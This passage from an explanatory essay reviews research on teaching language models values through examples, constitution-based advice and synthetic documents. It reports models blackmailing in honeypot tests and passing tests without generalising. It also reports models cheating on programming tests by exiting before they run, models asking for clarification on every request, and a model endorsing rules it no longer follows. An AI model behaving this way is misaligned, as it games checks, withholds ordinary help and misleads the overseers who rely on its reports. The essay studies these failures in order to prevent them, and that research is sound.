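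Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because the results were similar when the sets had exactly 8,000 transcripts. However, an assistant told to be open and deferential may have done more than give reasons, such as reporting a problem to a manager. The comparison shows that improved examples of the same refusal work better, and the most visible improvement is that they include reasons.

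### Advice instead of temptation

A model trained on situations very close to the test may learn to pass it without behaving better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial honeypots, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than later models did.

The researchers therefore built a set of conversations in which the user, not the assistant, faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect whose power grid is under attack from fast, automated ransomware asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to disrupt without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and describes ways to speed up approval without removing it.

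Three million tokens of such advice reduced misconduct on the honeypots as much as the 85-million-token set did. The resulting model also had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour among the experimental models on a broader automated audit. This is good evidence of fidelity, because the model was trained on giving advice but tested on whether it would act in its own interest when using tools.

Claude wrote the advice conversations in several steps. It divided the constitution into sections, invented a dilemma for each, drafted the user's message and improved it. It then answered with an instruction to follow the constitution, and finally rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. The researchers removed steps to find out which ones mattered:

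| Advice conversations | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| All steps | about 1% |
| Without improving the user's message | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answer | 19% |

Without the final rewriting, the advice barely improved on the model's starting figure of 22%. The topic and format of the conversations therefore don't explain why they worked. Similarly, in *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), advice and stories based on Claude's constitution improved several small models' behaviour, while matching texts based on a handbook about careful work did not.

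Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these conversations, and the researchers then trained the same model on them. It could evidently already apply the constitution well when given the relevant passage, and training on the rewritten answers taught it to do so without the passage. The best examples in the study thus came from a model applying written principles to particular cases, so it is hard to say whether the demonstrations or the principles produced the result.

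### Learning the constitution from documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that discussed the constitution, mixed with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories could narrate a character's thinking as well as its actions, and they were not about blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 19% rate cannot be compared with the 1% from the advice conversations, because the starting models and tests were different.

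A more direct comparison tested the same content in both formats by turning each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open questions about values. The researchers suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that question-and-answer training on unfamiliar facts may teach them that the assistant invents answers.

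The benefit of the documents persisted through further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But the models still gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" They had learned what Claude was supposed to value without fully adopting those values themselves. Wilson and Sperber's distinction between understanding a message and believing it also applies here.

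### What kind of showing this is

These experiments are the most direct comparison of examples and explanations in language models, but the examples are an unusual form of demonstration. A transcript contains no ostensive cue to indicate that the answer is a lesson, or that the assistant's reasons matter more than its choice of words. The model has to infer both from the statistics of many transcripts.

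A model trained on demonstrations can learn the wrong rule from them. When Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on a list of positive traits, the developers wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* explains that each example was reasonable, but the right response in all of them was to ask. A model can fit such data by learning to always ask, without learning when it should. The developers now search their training sets for overused patterns before training.

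Models also wrote most of the data. A person can supply a few samples to teach a model her writing style, as DITTO's users did, but she will not write 10,000 dilemmas with a considered answer to each. So the studies provide little evidence about how well a model would learn values from human demonstrators.

The two main studies are also not independent of each other. Li and Wichers worked on theirs as Anthropic fellows, and their three co-authors were Anthropic researchers who also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*. Both studies used data that Claude models or similar pipelines produced. Both found that explanations and examples work best together, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between rival companies would be.

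### Results from other laboratories

Some of that outside evidence comes from Google DeepMind, where training on example conversations improved the model on all four safety tests, which included long arguments with a hostile user and tasks with tools. Training on documents improved it on most of the tests, often adding to the gain from the conversations. But the documents were much harder to get right. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's other abilities. The early models trained on documents could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

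*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an earlier OpenAI experiment that found little lasting benefit from documents alone. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 texts about AI systems that choose to behave well. The texts improved its answers to multiple-choice questions close to their subject, but after training in reasoning, they made no overall difference when the model worked as an agent. In conversation, texts about badly behaved AI systems helped about as much as texts about good ones. The texts told stories instead of explaining the model's own principles, and no examples of good behaviour followed them. The result is therefore evidence against using documents alone, but not against the combination that Li and colleagues recommend.

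Rewards can also teach values that carry over to new situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report that the models improved well outside the areas they were trained on, and that the improvements held up under adversarial pressure.

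### When the examples contradict the documents

Combining demonstrations with written principles works only when the two are consistent, and a company's training data are seldom perfectly consistent. Baines and colleagues studied this with an invented job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, and another described dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both policies select the same crew.

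When the policies later diverged, each model followed its documents, which is a strong version of the cheese result. The model with the charter documents obeyed the charter 90% of the time, and the one with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other policy. One model's obedience to the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the other model's choice of the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The 164 examples outweighed about 190 million tokens of documents. The model that had mostly stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it in conversation about as readily as before.

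A learner that treats the examples as evidence of what the documents mean might be right to reinterpret the documents, since only the contrary examples distinguished the two policies. But asking the model about its values would not alert the developer to the change. The documents gave more protection in the email-agent test. With 2% contrary examples, Qwen2.5 took harmful actions 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them.

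Rules that appear only in documents also have a weak effect. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. A second model followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked cases of those two clauses with general descriptions, so part of the documents' effect came from the demonstrations they contained.

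Adding demonstrations of some rules could even make a model use the others less. Baines and colleagues invented "Python 4", a programming language with eight unusual rules, and demonstrated four of them. Use of the other four fell from 75% to 50% in the largest model over about 1,000 examples, and from 48% to 9% in the smallest. The models seem to have learned to leave those rules out because the examples never used them. A robot's owner could have the same trouble if she explained eight rules for the kitchen but demonstrated only four.

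### Beliefs that are already there

Ideas that a model already holds are particularly hard to change by training it on documents. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests, for example by making a program exit before the tests run, can become more dishonest and hostile in general. Telling the model during that training that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent this broader change. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to get the same effect in advance by using about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find flaws.

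The model adopted the view by every measure used, defending it in debates and approving of its own cheating. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents.

Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions, which the model had not previously associated with it, did steer what the model learned later. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. That would help explain why the cheese experiment worked, because a model has few existing associations with a taste for cream cheese. Jose and Stastny tested only one model, and they acknowledge that larger sets of documents might work better.

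A description of a value is also a poor guide to what training on the value will do. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on 49 values one at a time and measured how each affected 66 values. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal activity while applying the values predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45. Two values with similar descriptions may therefore affect a model quite differently, and a developer has to observe the model's behaviour to find out.

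### Telling the model that it is a lesson

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online essay, objects to making documents look like ordinary writing. It argues that capable models will recognise machine-written articles about admirable AI systems as fabrications, since nothing else in their training data refers to them. The author speculates that such models could come to distrust their makers.

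A commenter on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* replied that developers don't need to deceive the model and could say openly that the stories are synthetic and meant to give it a good start. The commenter doubts that this would make the stories less effective, and cites a 2025 study in which the apparent reliability of a document's source made little or no difference. Such a statement would be the closest thing in this research to an ostensive cue. The debate so far is about whether it would do harm, but an experiment could also test whether it helps.
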